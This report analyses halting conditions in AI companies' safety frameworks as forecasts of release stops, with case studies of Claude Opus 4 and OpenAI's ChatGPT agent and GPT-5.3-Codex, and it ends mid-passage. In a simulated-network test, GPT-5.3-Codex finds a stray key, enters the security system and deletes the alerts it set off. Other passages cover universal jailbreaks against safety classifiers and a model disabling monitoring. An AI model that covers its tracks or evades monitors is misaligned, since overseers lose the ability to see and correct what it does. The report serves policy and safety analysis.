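# Halting conditions in AI companies' safety frameworks as forecasts of when public releases would stop

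## What a halting condition says and what it would have to predict

A safety framework is a policy in which an AI company sets out which dangerous abilities it tests its models for and what it will do when it finds them. These abilities could contribute to mass death or very large economic damage, such as helping someone with little training make a biological weapon or carrying out cyberattacks without a human operator. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, has a Responsible Scaling Policy; OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has a Preparedness Framework; and Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework. Most of these policies include a halting condition, a clause that obliges the company to stop releasing or developing a model that has reached a stated level of dangerous ability if its safeguards are not yet sufficient.

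A company that promises not to release models above a certain level of ability without adequate protection can still release them once the protection is adequate. It can also stop a release for reasons that its framework does not mention. The date when models reach that level is therefore not enough to predict when public releases will stop.

### Where the frameworks came from

The idea came from ARC Evals (now METR), a research group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and Anthropic credited the group when it announced the first such policy in September 2023. Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely following the biosafety levels that the US government uses for dangerous biological materials. It placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at level 2, meaning that the model showed early signs of dangerous knowledge but was too unreliable to be of practical use to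 an attacker. Level 3 (ASL-3) would begin with a model that substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse above what search engines and textbooks already allow, or that showed early signs of being able to copy itself and operate without help. Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to protect them. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's interest in such policies, describes this commitment as perhaps the most notable part of the document.

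Under its 2023 policy, Anthropic planned to test a model after every fourfold increase in effective compute (a measure of training effort that also counts improvements in method), and every three months regardless. It aimed to have the tests trip early, with a sixfold margin before the level of ability it feared. If a test tripped and the safeguards for the next level already existed, staff would activate them and training would continue. If the safeguards did not exist, training would pause while staff checked whether the test had been too cautious. If the model proved to be close to the next level, training would resume only once the safeguards were in place. If the model was already past that level, the company would lock down access to its weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), and senior managers would consider deleting them.

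OpenAI (2023) followed on 18 December with a beta version of its Preparedness Framework. It covered four kinds of risk (cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats) and graded each as low, medium, high or critical. OpenAI would grade every model both with and without safeguards. With safeguards in place, a model had to score medium or below to be deployed and high or below to be developed further. The company's leadership would decide, and the board could reverse its decisions. OpenAI called pausing a last resort that might be necessary.

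In May 2024, at the AI summit in Seoul, the practice of two companies became a general commitment when sixteen companies signed the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each agreed to publish a framework and to name thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless it adequately reduced them. In the extreme case, the signatories committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". The commitments are voluntary, and the companies themselves assess the risk that remains after safeguards. Four more companies signed later, and twelve of the twenty had published a framework by December 2025. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of the published texts, lists six signatories that had not, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI. Of the other two, IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had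 published a framework for AI that runs on devices.

### What a company can stop

"Stopping" can mean stopping any of four activities. General release makes a model available to the public or to any paying customer. Restricted release gives only selected outside users access to the model, or to its most dangerous abilities. Internal deployment is use by the company's own staff and systems. Training comes before the other three but often continues alongside them, since a company may be training its next model while it sells the last one.

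A halt can apply to just one of these activities. Anthropic's 2023 policy required one set of protections, mainly security against theft, before the company trained an ASL-3 model, and a further set before anyone inside or outside the company used the model's outputs. The policy also allowed "tiered access", which might give a small group of vetted cancer researchers, for example, biological capabilities that the public could not have. OpenAI's beta permitted further development of a model that was too risky to deploy. It also counted restricting access to trusted parties as a possible safeguard, so OpenAI could comply by narrowing a release instead of abandoning it.

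METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve published frameworks and treats halts to deployment and halts to development as separate elements. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine frameworks and for halting development in eight. Only six companies have both: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and the Emirati company G42. Amazon, xAI and Naver have conditions for deployment alone, Magic and NVIDIA for development alone, and Cohere has neither. NVIDIA's framework therefore doesn't directly help a forecaster predict when public releases would stop, even if NVIDIA follows it strictly. Concentrating on general release is also practical, because outsiders can usually see whether a model is on sale, whereas a company may pause a training run without anyone hearing of it.

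A release stop is a decision to delay, restrict or cancel a general release. A company delays a release when it still intends to release the model but is waiting for something to change. It restricts a release when it gives the model, or the model's most dangerous abilities, only to selected users. It cancels a release when it gives up on releasing that model generally. One kind of stop can turn into another, as when a delay lasts so long that a successor replaces the model, so the classification can depend on when it is made.

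### A race between capability and safeguards

In its simplest form, a halting condition requires a company to stop if capability reaches T and safeguards fall short of S, and not to resume until S is met. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls the wider family of such rules "if-then commitments" and describes them as a key part of the frameworks. These commitments usually require a company to add safeguards, such as stronger security and real-time monitoring once a model can meaningfully help novices to make weapons. The duty to stop applies only if the company has not added the safeguards in time.

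Crossing the threshold therefore does not by itself stop a release. Suppose a model reaches T in March, during training, and the company plans to release it in June. If the safeguards meet S in May, the release goes ahead on schedule. (A framework that also covers development might have paused training from March to May, but the public would not have seen the pause.) If the safeguards do not meet S until August, the rule requires a two-month delay. In general, the delay for a model above T is the date its safeguards become sufficient minus its planned release date, or zero if that difference is negative.

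Companies can influence both dates. They can start on the safeguards early, and the frameworks encourage this. Anthropic committed in 2023 to forecast each model's abilities before training it, and OpenAI planned its own forecasts to gain lead time. Companies can also schedule a release around the safeguards, so that the rule slows the release without anyone announcing a delay. There are therefore few visible stops when a rule works well in this sense.

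The other difficulty is that the company usually judges both halves of the condition. Its own staff run most of the tests and decide whether the results amount to T and whether the safeguards amount to S. Outside testers and boards may take part, but the chief executive or a small group of senior managers normally makes the final decision. A forecaster therefore has to predict two judgements, made by people with an interest in the outcome, about quantities that nobody can yet measure very well.

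### Splitting the probability

For any planned general release, the probability of a stop divides as follows:

P(stop) = P(threshold judged crossed) × P(safeguards judged insufficient, given crossing) × P(rule honoured, given both) + P(stop where the rule did not apply)

The product covers the cases in which both halves of the condition hold, and the added term covers all the others, so no case is counted twice. "Honoured" here means only that the company stops. It may instead break the rule, rewrite it beforehand, or use an exception that the text allows. Using an exception is not a breach, but a forecast that the company would stop is wrong in all three cases.

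Suppose, as an invented example, that the company is 80% likely to judge that its next model crosses the threshold, 20% likely to judge its safeguards insufficient if so, and 70% likely to stop if it makes both judgments. The product is 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.112, or about one chance in nine, before adding the last term. The table shows the effect of changing one factor at a time.

| Factor | Starting value | Product if the factor rises by ten points | Product if the factor is certain |
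|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold judged crossed | 0.8 | 0.126 | 0.14 |
| Safeguards judged insufficient | 0.2 | 0.168 | 0.56 |
| Rule honoured | 0.7 | 0.128 | 0.16 |

The judgement on safeguards has by far the largest effect on the product. Complete certainty that the model will cross the threshold, which public discussion of dangerous capabilities tends to focus on, raises the product only from 0.112 to 0.14.

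The last term can matter just as much. In the example, both halves of the condition hold with probability 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, so the rule does not apply in the remaining 0.84. If the company stops one in ten of those releases anyway, for example because of a security breach or a government request, the total rises by 0.084, from 0.112 to 0.196. If it stopped a little over 13% of them, stops outside the rule would be as common as stops under it.

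These probabilities are hard to estimate, partly because they depend on one another. A company that expects to honour its rule has a reason to avoid the judgements that would trigger it. Anthropic made this argument when it dropped its pause commitment in February 2026. According to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company reasoned that reaching higher thresholds would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause, so it had an incentive not to declare that it had reached them. If that is right, a rule that a company is likely to honour may be less likely ever to apply, and a forecaster who estimates each probability separately will overestimate the chance of a stop.

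### How much the texts pin down

To use the decomposition, an outsider needs some idea of what would count as crossing a threshold and what would count as sufficient protection. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examines the frameworks on these points in the most detail. The researchers, who work at the risk-management organisation SaferAI, scored the twelve published frameworks against 65 weighted criteria drawn from established practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They grouped the criteria under four dimensions of equal weight: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governance. Each framework received a mark on each criterion from 0%, for no mention, to 100%, and "we may consider" earned less than "we will". Two researchers did the initial scoring and two others checked all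 the marks for consistency.

The overall scores were low, with a median of 18%. Anthropic came first with 34% and OpenAI second with 33%, followed by G42 (24%), Meta (21%) and Google DeepMind (20%). Cohere was last with 8%. A company that copied the best provisions among the twelve would have scored 51%, so the low scores are partly due to companies leaving out provisions that others have already written down.

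One criterion is whether the company has a clear policy to put development on hold when it cannot achieve the required safeguards. The highest mark was 50%, which four companies received. The researchers' comments identify weaknesses in individual texts. OpenAI committed to halting development at its Critical level but did not address withdrawing a model already in use. Anthropic, in the version of May 2025, committed to pausing the training of more capable models but used weaker language about deployment, promising to act promptly to reduce the interim risk. Meta would stop only for a model that would "uniquely enable" one of its catastrophe scenarios, and xAI wrote that it "may" temporarily shut a system down. METR recorded whether a text contains a halting condition, while Stelling and colleagues marked how binding it is. Together, their findings suggest that halting conditions are common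 but rarely firm.

Their other findings concern the factor that mattered most in the worked example. No company scored above 10% for setting numerical standards for its safeguards against misuse. The researchers give the example of requiring that jailbreaks, which are tricks to get a model to ignore its restrictions, succeed less than 1% of the time. Capability thresholds were a little more definite. OpenAI, for instance, described one of its levels for AI self-improvement as a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. Nine of the twelve companies scored 50% or more for defining how they make go/no-go decisions. An outsider can therefore often learn who will decide on a release, but can learn much less about what would lead them to decide against it.

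The researchers acknowledge that their benchmark is aspirational, and they assessed documents rather than conduct. A company with strict internal practice and a thin public text would therefore score badly. A company can also do less than its text promises, as xAI did when it released Grok 4 without the published evaluation results that its framework had promised. The researchers also disclose that SaferAI had helped G42 write its framework. These limits matter little for this report, because a low score means that the text leaves open whether a company would stop, not necessarily that the company is unlikely to. Stelling and colleagues likewise write that vague commitments make company decisions difficult to predict.

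### Promises, forecasts and how to score them

A halting condition is primarily a promise, and it can be a good one without predicting when releases will stop. A company might have sufficient safeguards ready for every model that crosses its threshold. It could then follow its rule for years without stopping a release, and anyone who expected stops because of the rule would be wrong each time. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that its aim was to enable the safe use of powerful models, not to prohibit their development, so this outcome would have counted as success. Another company might keep every promise in its framework and still cancel several releases for reasons the framework does not cover.

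Williams and Freund, writing for the research organisation GovAI, saw some use in Anthropic's commitment to pause as a promise but put little trust in it as a prediction. Even while the commitment stood, they thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause. They were still concerned to see it go, because it had made deploying a model without adequate safeguards more damaging to the company's reputation.

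Scoring the conditions as forecasts means comparing what the text implied before the decision with what the company then did. It is a hit if a condition required a stop and the company delayed, restricted or cancelled the general release. It is a miss if the company stopped a release when no halting condition required it to, and a false alarm if a condition required a stop and the general release went ahead. If the text implied no stop and none came, the forecast was also correct but rather uninformative.

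The comparison has to use the whole condition, because someone who expects a stop whenever a model crosses the capability threshold will record many more false alarms than someone who also considers the safeguards. If a company rewrites a clause shortly before a release, the comparison has to use the earlier wording, because a forecaster would have had to rely on it.

A count of correct forecasts can also make a rule look like a better predictor than it is. Imagine a thousand releases by the same invented company, with its one-in-ten rate of stops for other reasons. On average there would be 112 hits, 48 false alarms, 84 misses and 756 releases where the rule called for no stop and none occurred. A forecaster who followed the rule exactly would be right 868 times. A forecaster who always predicted that the release would go ahead would be right 804 times, without reading a framework or knowing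 in advance what the company would conclude about its own model.

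## Claude Opus 4: a threshold that could not be ruled out, and a release that went ahead, May 2025

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It was the company's first model that staff could not show to be safely below the threshold for help with weapons of mass destruction, so the policy required ASL-3 safeguards before release. Anthropic had already prepared those safeguards and released the model with them in place, without any announced pause.

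### The rule in early 2025

When Anthropic announced its policy in September 2023, it described the pause it had committed to as temporary and "implicitly" required by its safety levels. It also assured customers that the policy would not disrupt the availability of its products, and compared the policy to the testing that car and aircraft makers do before bringing a product to market. In the policy itself, Anthropic predicted that the ASL-3 requirements would be "difficult, binding constraints" that might become relevant within a year or two. It promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause in training, or a long delay between training a model and releasing it.

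By early 2025 the second version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) was in force. It paired each capability threshold with required safeguards. One threshold covered models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. A model at that level had to meet both ASL-3 standards. The deployment standard required safeguards that could withstand persistent attempts at misuse, and the security standard required Anthropic to be highly protected against most attackers who might try to steal the model's weights. The other threshold covered models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher or dramatically speed up AI progress, and it required at least the ASL-3 security standard.

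Under the 2024 version, if Anthropic could not make the case that a model was unlikely to reach a threshold, it would "act as though" the model had passed it.

If the ASL-3 safeguards were not ready, a halt was the last of several options. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was in charge of the policy, could first approve interim measures that gave the same assurance, such as blocking some responses or switching to a weaker model for dangerous subjects. If these failed, Anthropic would withdraw the model and replace it with a less capable one, though it expected to do this rarely. It would also pause the training of any model at least as capable as the original until the security standard was in place.

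Under the full 2024 text, the best forecast was a general release under ASL-3, perhaps after a delay that outsiders would not notice. When Anthropic released its previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it had already acknowledged that models in the near future might need ASL-3, so it would probably not be able to rule out the threshold for the next one. It was also well on the way to having the safeguards. In October 2024 it had published non-binding plans for them, including filters on what users ask and what the model answers. A visible stop would have required both the planned safeguards and the interim substitutes to fail. A reader who knew only the 2023 announcement might instead have expected a pause as soon as a model came close to the threshold.

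### Tests that could not settle the question

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), the report on its testing of Claude Opus 4 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, distinguishes rule-out tests from rule-in tests. A model that fails a rule-out test lacks an ability that the threshold requires, so it is below the threshold. Showing that a model has crossed the threshold takes a rule-in test, which is harder to run and usually needs human participants. Anthropic concentrated on ruling thresholds out.

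The most direct evidence came from a controlled trial in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had ordinary internet resources, and the others also had a version of Claude without its safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The control group scored 25% on average, the group with Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42%, and the group with Claude Opus 4 scored 63%. Anthropic reported the last result as a 2.53× uplift over the control group.

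The table compares this and the other main tests with the lines that Anthropic drew for them.

| Test | Anthropic's line | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Planning trial | 2.8× or less is acceptable; 5× or more is a significant additional risk | 2.53× |
| Two long virology tasks | Below 50% rules ASL-3 out; above 80% rules it in | 83% and 72% |
| Weapons knowledge questions | Better than experts on 27 of 33 | 17 of 33 |
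| Virology questions with images | Expert average of 22.1% | Above the line, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet already was |
| Designing DNA that evades screening | A working design that evades several screening methods | No design both worked and evaded screening |
| General laboratory knowledge | Human level on all four tasks | Human level on three |

On one virology task the model scored above the line for ruling ASL-3 in, but in the planning trial it stayed below the line for acceptable risk. Anthropic still judged the trial result too close to that line to rule ASL-3 out, which seems reasonable given how uncertain the scores were. Both averages had a margin of 13 percentage points, and if each were off by its full margin in opposite directions, the uplift could be as low as about 1.3× or as high as about 6.3×. The trial also could not easily have shown that the model was above that line, because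 with the control group at 25%, even perfect plans from everyone using the model would have given an uplift of only 4×.

Expert judgement was also mixed. Deloitte's biosecurity staff questioned Claude Opus 4 over three days and found substantially increased risk in some parts of the path to a weapon, but also critical errors that would have stopped many real attackers. Every participant in the planning trial made at least one critical mistake. Several outside testers said the model performed qualitatively differently from any they had tested.

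It is also unclear how well such tests measure the risk. Anthropic called written trials much weaker proxies for real attacks, which also require materials, persistence and practical laboratory skill. Ho and Berg (2025) asked the same question about the whole industry's tests a few weeks after the launch, in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), a comparison of seven developers, lists a trial of this kind for Anthropic and none for the other six, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta.

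The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision. They placed Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 as a "precautionary, provisional action", ruled out the need for the next level, and released Claude Sonnet 4 under the existing ASL-2 safeguards. Anthropic did not say that Claude Opus 4 had crossed the threshold. *Activating ASL3 protections*, the company's announcement that accompanied the launch, reserved the right to remove the new protections if further testing put the model below the threshold.

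### What Anthropic switched on

The main new safeguard against misuse was a set of classifiers, separate language models that read users' requests and Claude's answers as they appear and block dangerous ones. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), staff sorted possible uses into prohibited, borderline and clearly permissible, generated artificial examples of each, and trained the classifiers to tell them apart. At launch the classifiers covered only biological weapons. Anthropic meant them to stop universal jailbreaks, methods that reliably defeat a model's protections across many questions, because its advisers thought an attacker would need repeated help over a long period. It did not aim to stop people from looking up single facts, such as the chemical formula for sarin.

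To back up the classifiers, Anthropic added slower monitoring of past conversations, rewarded people who reported jailbreaks, and watched public forums and black markets. It planned to patch newly discovered jailbreaks within days or weeks. Vetted organisations could apply for exemptions from some of the filters.

To meet the security standard, Anthropic introduced more than 100 new controls. Anyone who needed access to the weights had to give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the access expired automatically. Company computers would run only approved software. Anthropic also began to limit how fast data could leave the systems that held the weights, though it called this control preliminary. Because the weights are large files, a low enough limit would make it hard to copy them out before someone noticed. About 5.2% of employees worked on security or related tasks, near the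 bottom of the 5–10% range that the standard anticipated.

The evidence that these safeguards were sufficient was weaker than the list suggests. When Anthropic repeated its biology-related test requests with the new filters on, the filters blocked every harmful answer, but these were simple, single requests, unlike those of a determined attacker. Its more demanding tests revealed a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks, for which the company said it had found remedies. Anthropic itself judged that it met the standard, though it admitted that its first implementation would "almost certainly not be perfect". It later discovered that some of its weapons filters had not been running.

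### Changes to the rule before it applied

Anthropic revised its policy three times between September 2023 and the launch. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives its reasons.

A model met the original autonomy threshold for ASL-3, early signs of self-copying, by succeeding at half of a listed set of tasks. Anthropic's October 2024 revision replaced this threshold with a checkpoint, which a model would reach when it could independently do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. Reaching the checkpoint would lead to more testing and faster preparation, but would not automatically require ASL-3. Anthropic explained that it no longer thought abilities at the original level were dangerous enough to need ASL-3 safeguards.

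In the same revision, Anthropic replaced fixed tests, which it reasoned might miss new risks or trigger too early, with a general argument that a model is far enough from each threshold. An outsider could in principle have compared a published score with a 50% line, whereas the new approach depended on how convincing Anthropic found its own argument. However, this version also introduced the rule that doubt about whether a model has crossed a threshold counts as crossing it, and that rule brought Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3.

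In March 2025, Anthropic split the threshold for AI research in two, to clarify which abilities would need more than ASL-3. A model that could automate the work of an entry-level researcher now required the ASL-3 security standard and a written case that the company had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. A model that could dramatically accelerate AI progress required at least the ASL-4 security standard, intended to stop theft by states. The split raised the minimum security for the more dangerous ability, but required only ASL-3 security for the lesser one, where the earlier text had anticipated something stricter.

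The March revision also dropped a 2023 promise to define the tests for each safety level before training a model at the level below. Anthropic said the promise added needless complexity because dangerous abilities do not fall into neat levels. It committed instead to reviewing all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

The last change took effect on 14 May 2025, days before the launch. The security standard had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". A footnote in the new version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), excluded all state-compromised insiders and all sophisticated ones. It defined a sophisticated insider as anyone who has standing access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access, so the standard no longer required protection from the employees best placed to steal the model.

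Anthropic gave two reasons for the exclusion. It thought that the weapons risk at this level came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a universal jailbreak was more likely than a theft to make this happen. It also thought that so few employees could steal the weights that they would not change the risk much. The first reason is plausible, but the second is weaker, since one thief could pass the weights to many people. Anthropic itself wrote that month that stolen weights would give attackers the lasting, unrestricted access it was most concerned about.

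*Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, appeared on launch day. If Anthropic had been changing its policy so that it could release Claude Opus 4, each change should have removed a requirement that the model was about to trigger. The removal of the autonomy threshold fits this poorly because it came seven months earlier, and so does the split in the research thresholds, which did not affect a decision about weapons. The dropped promise fits better, because at launch Anthropic had described the weapons-related ability that would call for ASL-4 but had not yet set out the safeguards. The insider change is the strongest evidence for the charge, since it narrowed a standard that the company was about to declare met.

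### A halting condition that became a launch requirement

Soon after releasing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic decided to apply ASL-3 to its next frontier model, whether or not testing showed that it was necessary. It wanted the safeguards ready before they were needed, and time to improve them in use. Because Anthropic started early, the halting condition became a requirement to meet before launch and caused no delay, or at least none that was publicly visible.

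There is a good case that the rule was working. In February 2026, when Anthropic replaced its pause commitment, it wrote that the policy was meant to compel it to treat safeguards as requirements for launching new models. It credited the ASL-3 standard with pushing it to develop better classifiers, and said that the whole set of safeguards had proved feasible at reasonable cost. This is the company's own account, but the launch provides some support for it, because Anthropic released two models together and applied the expensive safeguards only to the one its tests could not clear.

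The release of Claude Opus 4 is only weak evidence that Anthropic would follow its rule if that meant holding back a finished model. Anthropic treated an uncertain result as a crossing of the threshold, and it prepared this particular set of safeguards in time. The safeguards may have delayed the launch by some weeks, or not at all. Anthropic did not publicly face a situation where the model was finished and the safeguards were not, so we don't know what it would have done. The release is even weaker evidence about higher safety levels, whose safeguards might be much harder to build.

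The full text implied a release with safeguards, so it was accurate as a forecast. Anyone who expected the threshold alone to stop the release would have been wrong. The insider footnote leaves some doubt about this score, because a fair comparison uses the wording in force before the late change, and Anthropic's published account assesses its security only against the new wording. The two-person rule for access to the weights may well have met the old standard too. If it did not, the earlier text would have required equivalent interim protection or a restriction on the model, and the release on schedule would count against the policy as a forecast.

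## OpenAI's High threshold: models released with added safeguards, 2025 to 2026

In July 2025, two months after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, OpenAI similarly released a model that might have crossed its threshold for biological weapons, and added safeguards as a precaution. In February 2026 it did the same with a model that might have crossed its threshold for cyberattacks. The later release led to a dispute over whether OpenAI had followed its own rule.

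### From a score to a judgement

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) allowed the company to deploy only models that scored medium or below with safeguards. A model that scored high without safeguards could therefore be released if the safeguards lowered its score to medium. OpenAI planned to check this by repeating the same tests on the model with its safeguards. The company restated the rule in February 2025, in an update on its voluntary commitments for the Paris AI summit (OpenAI, 2025), and replaced it two months later.

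The new version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), has two levels instead of four. A model is High if it could significantly increase existing risks of severe harm, and Critical if it could create new kinds of risk. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It can release a High model once safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of such harm. The table compares the two versions.

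| | December 2023 beta | April 2025 version |
|---|---|---|
| Condition for release | A score of medium or below with safeguards | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |
| Evidence about safeguards | The same capability tests, repeated on the protected model | A report on each route to harm, the safeguards against it and how well they work |
| Risks covered | Cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats | Cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and AI self-improvement |
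| High in biology | Helps an expert develop a new threat, or someone with basic training create any threat | Helps someone with basic training create a known threat |
| High in cybersecurity | Develops high-value attacks on hardened targets, or carries out a detailed attack plan, without human help | Automates whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities |

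OpenAI dropped the repeated tests because it considered the approach flawed. One likely problem is that a model trained to refuse dangerous requests would score poorly on them even if a determined user could get around the refusals. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025) describes the new requirements as stronger. They do focus on the right question, whether the safeguards would hold against an attacker. But it is harder to forecast when they would stop a release, because no score marks the point at which a risk is sufficiently minimised.

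The narrower scope removed some conditions that could have stopped a release. Under the beta, a highly persuasive model would have needed safeguards before release. OpenAI now handles persuasion outside the framework, saying it does not fit the definition of severe harm. The only specific requirement for a model that reaches High in AI self-improvement is tighter security.

OpenAI left the decision-making much as it was. OpenAI's leadership appoints a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders, which reviews the test results and the safeguards. The group can recommend release, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards insufficient and suggest how to make them adequate. The chief executive or a designee approves or rejects the recommendation and can also decide without the group. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them.

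The April 2025 text therefore implied that OpenAI would release a High model with added safeguards, and would delay it only if those safeguards were not ready. OpenAI also promised to start work on safeguards as soon as a model seemed likely to cross a threshold, which made a delay less likely. It listed possible safeguards against misuse, including training models to refuse harmful requests, monitoring their use, and limiting the most dangerous abilities to trusted users, and described these as examples rather than a checklist.

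### Biology: ChatGPT agent, July 2025

OpenAI gave about a month's notice that a model was likely to cross the biology threshold. It wrote in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* that it expected upcoming models to reach High. Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025) reported the same warning from OpenAI's executives on 18 June. On 17 July OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that could browse websites, run code and fill in forms on its own computer.

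According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the company had no "definitive evidence" that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. It treated the model as High because earlier models had been close to the threshold and small improvements could add up to crossing it. The model was better than its predecessors at finding errors in laboratory procedures, but still scored below the median expert. On ten very hard questions that required searching the scientific literature, it answered four correctly, compared with an average of 1.5 for OpenAI's earlier model o3. Seven outside experts tried a version that did not refuse requests. They thought it might do days of research in minutes, but it also made errors that could set an attacker back by months.

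OpenAI also ran a trial with people who had no background in biology. They took two one-hour quizzes on producing anthrax or the poison abrin, one with ChatGPT agent and one with only search engines and similar resources. The average score on abrin was 50.5% with the model and 44.7% without it. On anthrax it was 36.9% with the model and 37.8% without. OpenAI had designed the trial to detect a large benefit and found none, but a modest one is still possible. Because the participants used a version with safeguards, the result is also weak evidence of what the model could do without them.

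The safeguards resembled Anthropic's. OpenAI trained the model to refuse help with weapons and to withhold detailed instructions that could be used for either peaceful or harmful purposes. A fast classifier picked out conversations about biology, and a slower model then checked whether each answer was safe to show. On deliberately difficult examples, the slower model caught about 84% of what it should have blocked. OpenAI also banned users who sought help with biological weapons and paid selected researchers to look for jailbreaks. It was preparing a trusted access programme that would give vetted customers in biodefence and the life sciences a less restricted version of the model.

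The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, developed seven universal jailbreaks before the launch, and OpenAI patched them all. The Safety Advisory Group then concluded that the safeguards were sufficient.

Reactions to the launch depended on which part of the rule reviewers examined. *Risky Business*, a review by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised the precautionary rating as a model for other companies. *ChatGPT Agent*, a critique published a week after the launch, pointed out that OpenAI had not clearly claimed to have the security controls that the framework requires for a High model. It added that the standard was so vague that outsiders could hardly disprove such a claim.

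OpenAI announced ChatGPT agent and began releasing it on the same day, according to its *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025). Subscribers to the cheaper Plus and Team plans had to wait, which BGR's *Demand For ChatGPT Agent Is So High* attributes to heavy use by Pro subscribers. OpenAI finished releasing it to Plus and Team subscribers on 24 July, according to BGR's *New ChatGPT Agent AI Is Now Available To Plus Users Worldwide*, and added business and education customers on 8 August. OpenAI had been working on the biology safeguards for more than a year, and there was no public sign that they delayed any part of the release.

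The rating soon became routine. In August 2025 OpenAI also treated GPT-5's reasoning model as High in biology, followed by later models in the series. In 2026 it applied the rating to GPT-5.5 and to GPT-Rosalind-5.5, a model for the life sciences. Under the framework, OpenAI can reuse safeguards and expects most releases to need few new ones. The biology threshold was therefore most likely to cause a delay the first time a model reached it. After that, a delay would probably require the existing safeguards to fail or a model to reach a higher level.

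### Cybersecurity: GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026

OpenAI also gave notice before its models reached High in cybersecurity. When it released the coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, it rated the model below High but expected models to cross the threshold "in the near future". It released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026 and treated it as High.

The evidence came mainly from three tests. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) matches them to three skills that past attackers had needed to cause severe harm. On professional hacking puzzles, the model did as well as its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex. On a test of how consistently it could break into vulnerable web applications, it scored 90% and its predecessor 87%, a difference of about one challenge out of 34. It improved most clearly on attacks against simulated networks, completing 12 of 15 scenarios, up from its predecessor's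 eight. In one scenario that it was not counted as solving, it found a stray key, used it to enter the security system and deleted the alerts it had set off.

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass OpenAI's thresholds on all three tests. OpenAI considered this necessary but not sufficient for a High rating, because real networks are messier than simulated ones and have people defending them. The model completed none of the more realistic, multi-stage attacks that the security company Irregular gave it. OpenAI still concluded that it could not rule out High capability. Anthropic had reached a similar conclusion about Claude Opus 4 and weapons.

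Safeguards are harder to design for cybersecurity because defenders need many of the same skills as attackers. OpenAI trained the model to refuse clearly harmful requests, such as stealing passwords, and again used a classifier backed by a slower model to monitor conversations. OpenAI also kept a record of risky behaviour for each account and sent some risky requests to a less capable model. Logged-in users could use the advanced abilities by default, but anyone who often used the riskier ones had to verify their identity through Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme OpenAI launched on the same day as the model.

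These safeguards had known weaknesses at launch. Hired testers found six universal jailbreaks that fully defeated the monitor and 14 that partly did, in 1,375 hours of attempts. The UK AI Security Institute found another in about ten hours. OpenAI judged the six complete jailbreaks "not blocking", meaning they were no reason to hold back the release, and promised to fix them. It argued that the monitor was only one layer of protection and that a user who got past it could still lose their account. That is reasonable, but OpenAI had patched the institute's attacks on ChatGPT agent before declaring that product's safeguards sufficient, so someone who took that launch as the standard might have expected GPT-5.3-Codex to wait.

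OpenAI released the model and published its system card on the same day. The card mentions a later launch on the API, which developers use to build the model into their own products, but does not link the delay to the High rating. So the threshold at most delayed API access to a model that was already publicly available.

### The dispute over misalignment safeguards

Within days, the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework called for. Nolan (2026) reported the allegation and OpenAI's reply in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. The law, SB 53, requires large AI companies to follow the frameworks they publish.

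The missing safeguards were those against misalignment, the risk that a model acts against its developers' intentions. A model with strong hacking skills might, for example, disable the systems OpenAI uses to monitor it. The framework requires these safeguards "for large-scale internal deployment" of a model that is High in cybersecurity.

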